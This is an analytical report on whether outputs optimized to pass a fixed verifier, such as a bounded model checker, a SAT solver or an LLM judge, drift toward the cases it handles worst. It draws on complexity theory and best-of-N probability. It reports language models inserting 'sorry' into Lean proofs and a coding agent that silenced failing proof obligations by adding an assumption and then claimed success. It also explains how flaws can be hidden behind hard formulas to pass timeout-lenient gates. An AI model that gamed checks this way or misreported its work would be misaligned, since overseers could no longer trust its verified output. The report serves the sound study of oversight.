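# Optimizing outputs to pass a fixed verifier: do they drift toward the cases it handles worst?

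## Fixed verifiers, what they return, and the two claims at issue

A verifier, or checker, is a procedure that examines an artifact (a program, a proof, a design, an answer) and returns a verdict. Test suites, proof checkers, logic solvers and AI models that grade other models' work are all verifiers. People mostly trust a verifier because of its record on ordinary material, such as quickly deciding most of the programs engineers gave it and rarely being wrong. That record is harder to interpret once an optimizer, an automated process, produces the material and keeps whatever the verifier approves. The verifier is "fixed" if nobody changes it while the optimizer works against it. One claim is that the optimizer's outputs may gather where the verifier works worst. A separate claim is that the old record may stop predicting much about those outputs. How far each claim holds depends on what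 the verifier returns and what people do when it returns nothing useful.

### A program checker with a 60-second limit

The running example is ESBMC, a tool that tries to determine whether a C++ program can misbehave, for instance by reading outside an array or overflowing an integer. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) ran it on 8,918 solutions to competitive-programming tasks, with a limit of 60 seconds per program. People wrote 1,695 of the solutions, and three open-weight language models wrote the rest.

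ESBMC is a bounded model checker. It repeats the body of each loop a fixed number of times (ten in this study), turns the code into a logical formula, adds the condition that some safety check fails, and passes the result to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. SMT solvers add arithmetic and data types to what SAT solvers handle, which is only true-or-false variables. *CBMC* (2023) describes an older tool for C that uses the same method.

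Take a program that reads an unsigned 32-bit number x, computes y = x + 1, and is supposed to guarantee y > x. The formula for "this can go wrong" is

y = (x + 1) mod 2³² and y ≤ x.

The assignment x = 4,294,967,295, y = 0 satisfies the formula, so the program has a flaw. If the program first rejects every x above 100, the formula gains the condition x ≤ 100 and no assignment satisfies it. "Satisfiable" therefore means the program has a flaw, and "unsatisfiable" means it has none among the executions the formula covers.

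### What can come back

When the solver finds a satisfying assignment, the tool reports a flaw and the inputs that trigger it. ESBMC did so for 2,058 programs. Some of these reports matter little in practice, because ESBMC allows any input, including ones the task rules out. One program failed only when the length of a list was given as the most negative integer the machine can represent.

For 1,501 programs ESBMC reported success, which means that no violation exists within ten rounds of each loop.

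The largest group, 3,036 programs, timed out. A timeout gives no information about the program, and whether one occurs depends on how busy the machine is. Two runs of the same configuration disagreed on 537 programs. Allowing more computation does not always help. When Mahmud and colleagues doubled both the loop bound and the time limit on the unedited programs, the share that ESBMC decided fell from 21.7% to 16.8%.

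A solver can also stop by itself and report "unknown". SMT-LIB (2026), the standard language for SMT solvers, allows three responses and uses "unknown" for any inconclusive search, whether because of a resource limit, the solver's incompleteness or something else. In this report, "timeout" means that the allowance ran out and "unknown" means that the solver stopped early, though many tools merge the two. CPAchecker, a verifier for C, returns TRUE, FALSE or UNKNOWN, where UNKNOWN covers everything it could not decide with the given resources and settings (Baier, Beyer and colleagues, 2024, *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0*). *A case study in formal verification of a Java program* (2018) describes a large space of inputs for which solvers time out or fail, producing neither a proof nor a counterexample, even after a person has annotated the loops. The 2,315 programs that ESBMC could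 not parse, and the 8 on which it aborted, also ended without a decision.

The remaining two outcomes are harder to notice because the verdict looks like a success. In an unmodeled case, the specification or the verifier's model of the world leaves something out. ESBMC passed one program that counts how often a loop runs, but for large inputs the loop runs more than 2³¹ times, far beyond the tenth round, and the counter overflows. CPAchecker assumes 32-bit Linux by default, and the same C code can behave differently on another platform.

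Machine-checked proofs have the same gap. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant whose small core, the kernel, checks every proof. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing lean-zip, a compression library with Lean proofs, in more than 105 million automatically generated runs. The verified code showed no memory errors. The archive parser, which had no proofs, crashed, and Lean's runtime, which every Lean proof assumes is correct, had a buffer overflow. In their MIT lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) call the broader problem specification risk, meaning that the kernel can check that a proof matches a theorem but not that the theorem states what its author meant.

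A soundness bug is an error in the verifier that makes it accept something false. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) found four solvers, including the widely used z3, that wrongly report "unsatisfiable", as well as defects in three programs that check solvers' proofs. *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) records a kernel bug that let a malicious program pass off a false proof of any statement. According to Openwall (2026), the bug was discovered through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory.

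### Why a flaw is easy to confirm and its absence is not

When a verifier reports a flaw, it returns a counterexample, which is a list of input values that anyone can run the program on to watch it fail. A report of "no flaw" doesn't come with comparable evidence. As Philipp points out, an "unsatisfiable" result leaves nothing to inspect unless the solver also writes out a proof.

Complexity theory describes this asymmetry with two classes of yes-or-no questions. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate, meaning evidence that a computer can read and check in time polynomial in the length of the question. "Can this program misbehave within ten rounds of each loop?" is in NP, since a bad input is the certificate. coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a certificate, such as "Is this program safe within ten rounds?", where the same bad input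 shows that the answer is no.

NP and coNP might still turn out to be equal, in which case some proof format would give every safe program a short proof of safety. Most complexity theorists assume that no such format exists (NP ≠ coNP), but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP. If they are right, then in any proof format, the shortest proofs of some unsatisfiable formulas grow faster than any polynomial in the formula's length. A faster solver does not get around this, because it would still have to write out those long proofs.

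That leaves plenty of formulas with short proofs. Philipp gives one with two variables and four conditions: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y", "not x or not y". If x is false, "x or y" forces y to be true, which violates "x or not y", so x must be true. But then "not x or y" forces y to be true, which violates "not x or not y". These two steps refute the formula, and a simple program can follow them without any search. Real proofs are longer; the largest in Philipp's test collection takes up 4.6 gigabytes. All of this concerns programs with a loop bound. Without one, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever goes wrong.

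### Worst case and typical case

NP ≠ coNP is an assumption about the worst case. It implies that very hard formulas exist, but it doesn't determine how often anyone encounters one. Typical-case statistics measure that frequency only for a particular source of artifacts.

Let t(x) be the time the checker needs for program x. The worst case for programs of length n is the maximum of t(x) over all of them. The typical-case timeout rate is the probability that t(x) exceeds 60 seconds when x comes from a source D, such as the solutions people submitted to a contest. Unlike the maximum, this rate is defined only once D is specified. Solvers are useful because typical cases are much easier than the worst case. A low timeout rate on human code does not rule out formulas that a solver cannot handle in any practical amount of time.

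An optimizer is a new source of outputs, which need not resemble those from the old source or the worst case. Even a change of author can substantially change how often a verifier reaches a definite verdict. ESBMC initially reached one on 7.1% of human-written programs and 16.5% to 33.3% of model-written ones, depending on the model. After small source edits that preserved the programs' meaning, the order reversed, with definite verdicts on 58.9% of the human programs and 33% to 39% of the model programs. Subtracting the parse failures after these edits leaves a timeout rate of roughly 20% for the human programs and 34% to 44% for the model programs. Most of the reversal occurred because human authors often included a line for a convenience header file that ESBMC cannot parse.

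Nobody had selected or trained these programs against ESBMC, so the gap is no evidence that optimization pushes programs toward hard cases. It does suggest caution about applying a rate from one source to another, since something as minor as a header file can affect the rate more than whatever it was meant to measure.

### What happens after a timeout

An approval rule turns the verifier's verdict into a decision, and rules differ mainly in how they handle undecided cases. "Approve on timeout" lets an artifact through unless the verifier finds a flaw. "Reject on timeout" lets it through only if the verifier proves that it has no flaw. "Send to a human" passes undecided artifacts to a reviewer. We assume that each rule treats an unknown like a timeout.

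Suppose a program crashes only when two of its inputs multiply to one particular large number. To find the crash, the solver has to factor that number, which may well take more than 60 seconds. The table compares this program with others under the three rules.

| Submitted program | Approve on timeout | Reject on timeout | Send to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw that the solver finds in time | rejected | rejected | rejected |
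| Flaw behind a hard multiplication (timeout) | approved | rejected | reviewer decides |
| Correct, but slow to analyze (timeout) | approved | rejected | reviewer decides |
| Flaw beyond the tenth loop round (unmodeled), with all else proved in time | approved | approved | approved |
| Flaw that a soundness bug turns into "no flaw" | approved | approved | approved |

Approving programs on timeout rewards any program that is hard to analyze, and such programs are often easy to produce, since any awkward arithmetic may be enough. Rejecting on timeout removes that reward but also rejects good programs, and it leaves the verifier's wrong approvals open to exploitation. Sending timeouts to human review rewards programs that are slow to analyze and look fine to a tired reviewer. On the ESBMC collection, about 60% of all programs would go to the reviewer, including both the timeouts and the programs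 that ESBMC could not parse or process.

In the same data, the choice of rule makes a large difference before any optimization starts. Mahmud and colleagues also ran many of the programs under sanitizers, which check a running program for memory errors and overflows, and found faults in 657. ESBMC had flagged 120 of those, timed out on 290, failed to parse 145, aborted on 3 and reported success on 99. A gate that rejects everything undecided would have approved 99 of the 657, or 15%. With the same checker, a gate that approves on timeout but still rejects programs ESBMC cannot parse or process would have approved 389, or 59%.

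### Optimizers that need no bad intent

Three kinds of optimizer recur in the evidence. Best-of-N draws N candidate outputs and submits the one the verifier rates highest. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that the kinds of output the verifier approved become more likely. Program search keeps a pool of candidate programs, alters them, and carries forward the ones that score well. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robot control, describes some that rank candidate actions while a robot is running and others that supply the reward in training.

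In all of these procedures, selecting on the checker's verdict can favor flaws the checker misses without any intention to deceive, though some systems may aim to deceive. If a hundred drafts include one with a flaw that the checker misses, and the checker rejects the other ninety-nine, best-of-100 submits the flawed one, even if nothing in the process represented the flaw. Freer and Subramanian make a similar observation about language models that write Lean proofs. A model may not be trying to fool anyone and will still find workarounds that compile, such as inserting the keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. Philipp cites an industrial report of a coding agent that silenced failing proof obligations by adding an assumption, then reported success.

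The general idea is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. In the extremal variant, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, an intervention itself breaks the relationship, and in the adversarial variant, another agent with different goals breaks it. The regressional and extremal variants need only selection pressure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the extremal variant as the harder of the two to anticipate, because behavior changes sharply and often without warning. *On Goodhart's law, with an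 application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that how much damage to expect depends on how heavy-tailed the gap between measure and goal is.

### The drift claim and the transfer claim

The drift claim is that a growing share of submissions falls among the verifier's hard instances or unmodeled cases as optimization for approval increases. A hard instance is an input on which this particular verifier times out, gives up or answers wrongly. Let H be the set of hard instances and unmodeled cases, and let D(k) be the distribution of submissions at optimization strength k, where k might count drafts per submission or training steps. Drift means that the probability that a submission drawn from D(k) is in H rises with k.

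The claim is too easy to defend when stated that loosely. Under "reject on timeout", one would expect timeouts to become rarer, but a defender of drift could always reply that the problem has moved to another part of H. A fair test requires choosing in advance a weak point that the approval rule rewards. It would count against drift if the share of submissions at that weak point stayed flat or fell while k rose by a large factor and the verifier and the rule stayed fixed. For unmodeled cases and soundness bugs, the test also needs a second source of truth, as the sanitizers were for ESBMC, because the verifier's own verdicts cannot reveal them.

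The transfer claim is that statistics measured on ordinary material, such as a verifier's timeout rate or its false acceptance rate (the share of wrong artifacts it accepts), don't transfer to a strong optimizer's output. A statistic transfers if it holds for that output, exactly or within a known factor. Wan and colleagues find three ways in which people validate robot verifiers: agreement with labels on a fixed set of recordings, the quality of the policy trained with the verifier, and a deliberate search for inputs that it scores wrongly. The first is a typical-case statistic, and the transfer claim amounts to doubting that it predicts the other two.

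A successful prediction made in advance would count against the transfer claim. Someone would measure the rate on human-written programs, commit to a factor by which the rate among submissions could differ, and then optimize hard against the verifier. The prediction would succeed if the rate among submissions stayed within that factor at several strengths of optimization. One success with weak optimization would be weak evidence.

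Either claim can be true without the other. If drift raised the share of hard instances by a predictable amount, the ordinary statistic could be corrected and would still be useful. Transfer could also fail without drift. An optimizer facing "reject on timeout" might learn to write short, plain programs that ESBMC settles in a second, with no more hidden flaws than before. The 20% timeout rate from human code would then be far too high for the optimizer's output.

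## Complexity theory: finding inputs that a known solver gets wrong

If P ≠ NP, every fast SAT solver gets some formulas wrong. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma proved that a realistic process can find such formulas if it has the solver's code and considerably more computing time than the solver uses (*If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case…*, 2007; conference version 2005).

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in time polynomial in the length of the input. SAT asks whether some assignment of true or false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. It is NP-complete, so for every problem in NP, a polynomial-time algorithm can translate each instance into a SAT instance with the same answer. If a polynomial-time algorithm solved SAT correctly on every formula, every problem in NP would therefore be in P.

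### The theorem

Let BSAT be any deterministic algorithm meant to decide SAT that takes at most nᵃ steps on formulas of length n. Gutfreund and colleagues describe a procedure, R, that takes n, a and the code of BSAT as input. R runs for at most n^(d·a²) steps, where the constant d is the same for every BSAT, and outputs at most three formulas. If P ≠ NP, BSAT gives the wrong answer on at least one of these formulas for infinitely many n.

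The assumption P ≠ NP is needed only to ensure that BSAT makes mistakes. If P = NP, a faulty solver's mistakes are also easy to find, because one can use a correct solver to search for a formula on which the two disagree. So the result holds for any polynomial-time algorithm that fails to decide SAT.

### Making the solver show its answers

Gutfreund and colleagues build a second algorithm, SSAT, which uses BSAT but answers "yes" only when it has a satisfying assignment. They need SSAT because BSAT might be wrong only on unsatisfiable formulas, for instance if it always answers "yes". Confirming such a mistake means confirming that a formula is unsatisfiable, and there may be no short certificate for that. So it may not work to write a formula that expresses "BSAT is wrong on some formula of length n" and run BSAT on it.

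SSAT first runs BSAT on the whole formula and answers "no" if BSAT does. Otherwise it sets the first variable to false, then to true, and runs BSAT on both resulting formulas. It continues with one that BSAT classifies as satisfiable and fixes the next variable the same way. Once every variable has a value, SSAT checks directly whether the values make the formula true.

The formula (x or y) and (not x or y) and (x or not y) is true only when x and y are both true. Setting x to false simplifies it to "y and not y", and setting x to true simplifies it to "y". A formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of its two simplified versions is, so if BSAT answers "yes" on the original and "no" on both simplified versions, its three answers contradict each other. Here the wrong answer is the one on "y", but SSAT doesn't need to identify it. SSAT reports an error and outputs all three formulas.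 It also reports an error if it has set every variable and the resulting formula is false, although BSAT answered "yes" on it. In that case it outputs only that last formula.

### Running the solver on a formula about its own failures

The statement to test is now φₙ: "some satisfiable formula x of length n exists on which SSAT does not answer 'yes'". This statement is in NP because we can check a certificate, made up of x and a satisfying assignment for x, by testing the assignment and running SSAT on x. The Cook–Levin theorem, which shows that SAT is NP-complete, gives a way to translate φₙ into an ordinary formula φ′ₙ. Any satisfying assignment for φ′ₙ encodes such an x and a satisfying assignment for x.

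The translation resembles what ESBMC does to a C++ program. It writes each step of SSAT's run as logical conditions. The formula stays reasonably short only because BSAT is fast.

If P ≠ NP, SSAT must miss a satisfiable formula at infinitely many lengths n. At each of those lengths φ′ₙ is satisfiable. R runs SSAT on φ′ₙ, which can end in three ways:

- SSAT reports an error. The formulas it outputs include one that BSAT got wrong, and R outputs them.
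- SSAT answers "no". BSAT must have answered "no" on φ′ₙ, which is satisfiable, so R outputs φ′ₙ itself.
- SSAT answers "yes" and supplies an assignment. R reads off x, a satisfiable formula on which SSAT does not answer "yes", and runs SSAT on x. Either SSAT reports an error, and R outputs the formulas from that error, or it answers "no". A "no" means that BSAT called x unsatisfiable, so R outputs x.

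A solver that always answers "no" ends in the second way, and the formula it gets wrong is φ′ₙ. With a solver that always answers "yes", SSAT usually reaches an assignment that fails, and the formula the solver gets wrong has every value filled in and is plainly false.

The same construction explains the a² in the exponent of R's running time. The length of φ′ₙ is polynomial in nᵃ, and SSAT's running time on φ′ₙ grows as that length to the power a.

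### How often the solver errs

Turning three formulas into an error rate requires a source that produces them. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, call a family of distributions samplable if a randomized algorithm, given n, outputs an input from the n-th distribution in polynomial time. Researchers use samplable distributions to model the inputs that could arise in practice, on the view that an efficient process produces those inputs. An optimizer that submits programs after a polynomial amount of computation is such a sampler.

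R can output formulas of two lengths, n and a longer one. A sampler that has to produce a formula of one exact length therefore runs R for two values of n and collects up to six candidates. If it picks one at random, BSAT gets that formula wrong with probability at least 1/6 at infinitely many lengths. At least one of the six positions holds a formula that BSAT gets wrong at infinitely many lengths, so a procedure that always outputs the formula in that position makes BSAT err with certainty at those lengths, but the proof does not identify the position.

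For randomized solvers, Gutfreund and colleagues assume NP ≠ RP, roughly that no efficient randomized algorithm solves SAT reliably, and prove an error probability of at least 3/100. The bound comes from multiplying 1/6 for picking the right candidate, about 1/2 for not knowing which of the two lengths contains the mistake, and 0.49 because a formula can count as a failure even if the solver is right on it up to 51% of the time. The product is about 0.041.

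Vereshchagin (2011), in *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper*, raised the solver's error rate. If the sampler need not produce formulas of an exact length, the original construction already gives almost 1/6, and a better way of choosing among the three formulas gives almost 1/3. The sampler runs the solver many times on each formula and counts its answers. If the more common answer on some formula comes up less than two-thirds of the time, the sampler submits that formula, because the solver will be wrong about a third of the time whichever answer is right. Otherwise, it picks among the three with weights that favor the formulas on which the solver is less consistent. Whether the rate can reach 1/2 is an open question. It can't go higher, since random guessing gets half the answers right.

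These are guaranteed minimums for a sampler built to find inputs the solver gets wrong, not estimates of how often a solver errs on inputs that people or AI systems submit.

### One hard source for each solver

The theorem shows that for every efficient solver there is a samplable distribution on which it often errs. It leaves open whether there is a single samplable distribution on which all of them often err. Cryptography needs a single distribution, because people choose their keys before they know which attack they will face. The sampler in the theorem runs the solver, so the solver has to be fixed first, just as a fixed verifier is in place before the optimizer starts work.

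Russell Impagliazzo described the possibilities in 1995 as five worlds, any of which might be ours:

| World | What holds in it |
|---|---|
| Algorithmica | NP questions are easy even in the worst case |
| Heuristica | NP questions are hard in the worst case, but each samplable distribution has an efficient algorithm that does well on it |
| Pessiland | Some NP questions are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions (easy to compute, hard to invert) |
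| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography does not |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists |

Gutfreund and colleagues add a possible world between Algorithmica and Heuristica, called Super-Heuristica, where NP problems would still be hard in the worst case but one algorithm would do well on every samplable distribution. Developers could build a single solver without worrying about where its inputs come from. The theorem rules this world out, because if P ≠ NP, every efficient solver does badly on some samplable distribution.

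This is the strongest support complexity theory gives for the transfer claim. Assuming P ≠ NP, no efficient SAT solver has a low error rate that holds for every efficient source of formulas. A low error rate can therefore hold only for a limited class of sources, and applying it to an optimizer requires an argument that the optimizer belongs to that class.

Ilango and Lombardi (2025), in *Cryptography meets worst-case complexity*, note that no one has ruled out Heuristica, even with NP easy on average and exponentially hard in the worst case. In such a world, developers could in principle answer each new optimizer with a new solver suited to its output, but this doesn't help a verifier that stays fixed. Ilango and Lombardi also prove a result under the strong cryptographic assumption that a secure form of indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This is a way of scrambling programs so that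 nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. Under that assumption, if solving SAT takes nearly brute-force time in the worst case, then there is a samplable distribution on which every solver takes nearly brute-force time.

Without that assumption, a single distribution can still be hard for every efficient solver, but its sampler is slower. Gutfreund and colleagues construct such a distribution by listing all programs in a standard order, picking one at random from the start of the list, running it for slightly more than polynomial time and giving its output to the solver. For every efficient solver, the sampler that the theorem provides is on the list, and the pool of programs to pick from slowly expands with the input length n until it includes that sampler. The solver then errs with probability at least 1/s(n) at infinitely many lengths, where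 s(n) can be any function that grows without limit, however slowly.

### Hard formulas that come with their solutions

R's output does not indicate which formula the solver gets wrong, or whether n was one of the lengths at which the method works. At Adam Smith's suggestion, Gutfreund and colleagues posed the problem of building a "dream-breaker", a procedure that outputs a satisfiable formula on which the solver fails, together with a satisfying assignment. Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan (2009) solved it in *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions*.

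They consider a search solver A, which either outputs an assignment that it has checked or gives up. Their formula Φₙ encodes the statement that A gives up on some satisfiable formula of length at most n but not too short. If A solves Φₙ for infinitely many n, this produces the inputs they need, because each solution contains a formula on which A gives up and an assignment that satisfies it.

Otherwise A fails on every Φₙ from some length on. Then each satisfiable Φⱼ is itself an example of what the larger formulas assert, a satisfiable formula on which A fails. A could not find a solution to a large Φᵢ, but one can be built from a smaller Φⱼ plus a solution to Φⱼ. That solution in turn consists of a still smaller formula plus its solution, and the chain continues down to a formula small enough to solve by brute force.

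For a checker like ESBMC, this result is about producing flaws that the checker misses and the producer can trigger at will.

Bogdanov and colleagues extend the construction to a single sampler that works against every search solver with a given time limit t(n). The sampler needs only the limit, not any solver's code, but it has to run for longer than the limit. They explain this asymmetry with Impagliazzo's story of Professor Grouse, who wants to embarrass the young Gauss with a problem that Gauss cannot solve but whose solution Grouse can show him afterwards. In their version, Grouse may spend more time preparing the problem than Gauss will spend on it. An optimizer that has hours to work against a 60-second check seems to be in Grouse's position. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam review a proof that more is possible if NP is hard on average. There is then a samplable distribution made up entirely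 of true statements for which no efficient algorithm can find the certificates.

### Weighting inputs by simplicity

Bogdanov and Trevisan reproduce a different kind of argument, which Ming Li and Paul Vitányi gave in 1992 for a result first due to Leonid Levin. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program, with its input, that prints the string x. The universal distribution gives x a weight of 2^(−K(x)), so strings with short descriptions get most of the weight. Under this weighting, average-case and worst-case difficulty coincide. If a polynomial-time algorithm errs with probability at most 1/n³ on inputs of length n, it makes only finitely many mistakes in total.

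To prove this, suppose algorithm A is wrong on some input of length n. A program can find the first such input by trying all strings of that length in order and comparing A's answer with the correct one. The program needs only the number n, which takes about log n + 2 log log n bits, plus a constant amount of code. The string's weight is therefore at least c/(n·(log n)²) for some constant c. For large n this exceeds 1/n³, which contradicts the assumed error rate, so A makes no mistakes beyond some length.

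No algorithm computes K, so the result doesn't provide a method for generating inputs. But it shows that a solver's first mistake may be one string among 2ⁿ and still have a very short description given the solver.

### From formulas to approval

Most of these theorems are about wrong answers, while the most common outcome in the ESBMC data was a timeout. This difference matters less for flawed programs, because Vereshchagin restates the original theorem for a deterministic solver that either finds a satisfying assignment or returns "don't know". At infinitely many lengths, the procedure then outputs a single satisfiable formula on which the solver returns "don't know". A slow solver can be made to return "don't know" as well by cutting it off at its time limit. A flawed program built on such a formula therefore passes under "approve on timeout" but not under "reject on timeout".

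Safe programs that take too long to check need a separate result, because their formulas are unsatisfiable. *Average-Case Hardness of Proving Tautologies and Theorems* (Monroe, 2022) surveys the known results. A hard sequence for a checker is a series of safe inputs that some program generates in polynomial time, but on which the checker's running time grows faster than any polynomial. A proof system for logical truths is p-optimal if proofs from every other system translate into it efficiently. Every correct checker for an NP-style safety question has a hard sequence if and only if no p-optimal system exists. Most researchers believe none does. This belief implies P ≠ NP, but nobody has derived it from P ≠ NP, so the timeout result needs a stronger assumption than the wrong-answer result. Monroe also conjectures that hard sequences are common, making up a positive share of all sequences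 in a natural listing.

The search's running time is a more serious obstacle. On a formula of length 1,000, a solver that needs n³ steps finishes within 10⁹ steps, about a second on an ordinary computer. Even if the constant d were 1, the bound on R's running time would be 10²⁷ steps, or some 30 billion years on the same machine. The samplers that work against all solvers at once are even less practical. Bogdanov and colleagues' sampler covers only the first n programs in a standard list. A solver with one megabyte of code is at around position 2^8,000,000 in such a list, so the guarantee would apply only to formulas at least that long.

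The theorems also guarantee mistakes only at infinitely many lengths, which could be very far apart. Vereshchagin proves that there are mistakes at every length by assuming that SAT is hard at every scale. Under a fixed time limit, the claim that hard inputs exist at large sizes is trivially true, because ESBMC will spend its 60 seconds just reading a program that is long enough. The theorems do not address inputs of ordinary size, which are the interesting case for real verifiers.

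Another objection is that φ′ₙ encodes a statement about the solver, and no customer wants a program whose only feature is that its safety depends on that statement. This objection holds for an optimizer that finds hard inputs by accident, but it is weaker for one that searches for them, because a hard formula can be attached to a useful program. The program does its job but also contains a line that crashes if part of its input satisfies φ′ₙ. Wrapping a formula in this program and running the checker is itself an algorithm for SAT, so the theorem applies to that whole procedure, even if the surrounding code changes the formula that the solver receives. Gutfreund and colleagues point out more generally that hard inputs for SAT translate into hard inputs for every other NP-complete problem. Whether the added line is approved then depends on whether anything in the approval process penalizes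 pointless code.

None of this establishes drift. R deliberately searches for errors by reading the solver's code and giving the solver a formula about itself, whereas best-of-N and reinforcement learning use only the verdicts. Access to the code may not be necessary, since Gutfreund and colleagues report a 2006 result by Albert Atserias that produces hard inputs for a small circuit just by querying it, but that method is also designed to find such inputs. The theorems show that an efficient procedure can generate inputs the solver gets wrong. They don't show whether selecting for approval leads to such a procedure.

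### The case that hard instances are rare

Some mathematicians draw nearly the opposite lesson from NP-completeness. In the 1990s, people working on group theory software noticed that simple methods kept succeeding on problems that no algorithm solves in general. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2007) describes the theory that grew out of this observation. A set of inputs is generic if its share of all inputs of size at most n tends to 1 as n grows. An algorithm solves a problem generically in polynomial time if it never gives a wrong answer and finishes in polynomial time on a generic set, though it may run forever on the other inputs.

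By this standard, some notoriously hard problems are easy. The halting problem asks whether a program ever stops, and no algorithm solves it for all programs. In one version, the programs are simple machines (Turing machines) that start at the left end of a tape, move along it, and crash if they step off that end. The generic method runs a machine until it first returns to an earlier internal state, and gives an answer only if the machine has halted or crashed by then. Half of all such machines crash on their first step. The rest move like a random walk as long as each state is new, and nearly all of them eventually fall off the end. The share left undecided tends to zero as the number of states grows.

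For 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which every condition involves three variables, the generic method looks for the eight conditions that together rule out every assignment to the first three variables. If all eight appear, the formula is unsatisfiable. Almost every long formula contains all eight under the encoding that Gilman and colleagues use.

They also argue that hard instances are difficult to locate. Cryptographers want them because they make good keys, but descriptions of where they lie have tended to prove wrong under further study. Nancy Lynch proved in 1975 that every decidable problem outside P has an infinite set of inputs on which each polynomial-time method succeeds only finitely often. Her construction runs through all possible algorithms, so nobody can use it in practice. Their everyday example is the simplex method for linear programming, which takes exponential time on inputs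 that Victor Klee and George Minty constructed. People use it hundreds of times a day, and it almost always finishes quickly.

This view is a strong argument against the idea that hard inputs turn up by themselves. It is a weaker defense of ordinary statistics, because counting all inputs of a given size equally is also a choice about where inputs come from. The 3-SAT formulas that the generic method settles contain an obvious contradiction, and hardly anyone would submit them to a solver. An optimizer also only has to find inputs that one fixed verifier handles badly, which is easier than producing Lynch's set, whose members must be hard for every algorithm.

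Another of their examples shows that an input can be very rare and still easy to make. The Post correspondence problem is to decide, given a list of pairs of words, whether some sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, spells the same text in its first words as in its second words. No algorithm solves it in general. The generic method answers "no" if no word in any pair is the beginning of its partner, and otherwise gives no answer. For 50 pairs of words of up to 50 letters over a two-letter alphabet, Gilman and colleagues derive a bound under which the method leaves fewer than about 2.3 in a trillion lists undecided. Random drawing would almost never produce an undecided list, but someone who has read the method can make one by changing a single word to match the start of its partner.

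## Probability and sampling: how selection changes what gets approved

Best-of-N uses more information about the verifier than drawing inputs at random, but less than building an input from knowledge of the verifier's method. It uses only the verdicts, though it can collect many of them. Its effect depends on how often the generator (the model or program that writes the drafts) is right and how often the verifier is wrong.

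### The share of approved outputs that are correct

Let p be the probability that one output of the generator is correct. Let τ be the true acceptance rate, the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and f the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. An output is correct and accepted with probability τp, and wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The share of accepted outputs that are correct, known as the precision, is therefore

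τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct output (τ = 1) and 1% of the wrong ones. If the generator is right half the time, 100,000 outputs include 50,000 correct ones, all accepted, and 50,000 wrong ones, of which the verifier accepts 500, so the precision is 99%. If the generator is right once in a thousand times, 100,000 outputs include 100 correct ones and 99,900 wrong ones, of which the verifier accepts 999, so the precision falls to about 9%.

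The false acceptance rate is 1% in both cases. So a verifier's error rate can stay the same while the outputs it approves become much less likely to be correct. An approval multiplies the odds that an output is correct by τ/f, here 100, whatever those odds were beforehand. When people call a verifier reliable because approved work has usually turned out fine, they are partly measuring how often the people who wrote the work get it right.

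Adding more verifiers would reduce f quickly if their mistakes were independent. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyzed the verdicts of eight language models judging 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. On average, the judges accepted about half of these answers. If they were equally lenient and erred independently, about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by at least six judges. The actual share was a third. Voting improves precision only if it lowers the ratio of false to true acceptances. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and that of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, so precision barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same voting cut wrong acceptances by a quarter and improved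 precision.

### Drawing until something passes

Suppose a verifier times out on 1% of flawed artifacts and the approval rule lets timeouts through. The 1% is only for illustration, since real timeout rates depend heavily on who wrote the programs. A single flawed artifact gets through with probability 1%. Among 300 independent tries, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

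This verifier is a strong filter when an author submits only once, but it is weak when an automated process can submit a few hundred drafts.

The calculation assumes that each try has an independent 1% chance of success. The 1% could instead be an average over tasks, with every flawed artifact timing out on one task in a hundred and none on the rest. Then 300 tries at a randomly chosen task would succeed 1% of the time, no more often than one try. Success rates also vary across real tasks, though less starkly. In data that Iyengar analyzed, the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from the MATH collection 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten independent tries at each would solve 96% of them. The measured rates for individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

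Iyengar also derives what happens when the generator is sometimes right. Suppose someone draws N drafts for one task, submits a randomly chosen accepted draft, and submits nothing if the verifier rejects them all. Write s = τp + f(1 − p) for the probability that the verifier accepts a draft. A correct draft is submitted with probability

(τp / s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The first factor is the precision, which does not depend on N. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the N drafts, which rises with N. For the generator that is right once in a thousand times, 100 drafts lead to a wrong submission 61% of the time, a correct one 6% and none 33%. More drafts reduce the 33%, but about 91% of submissions are wrong at every N. On a single task, repeated sampling against a pass/fail verifier therefore makes a wrong submission more likely without making the average submission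 worse.

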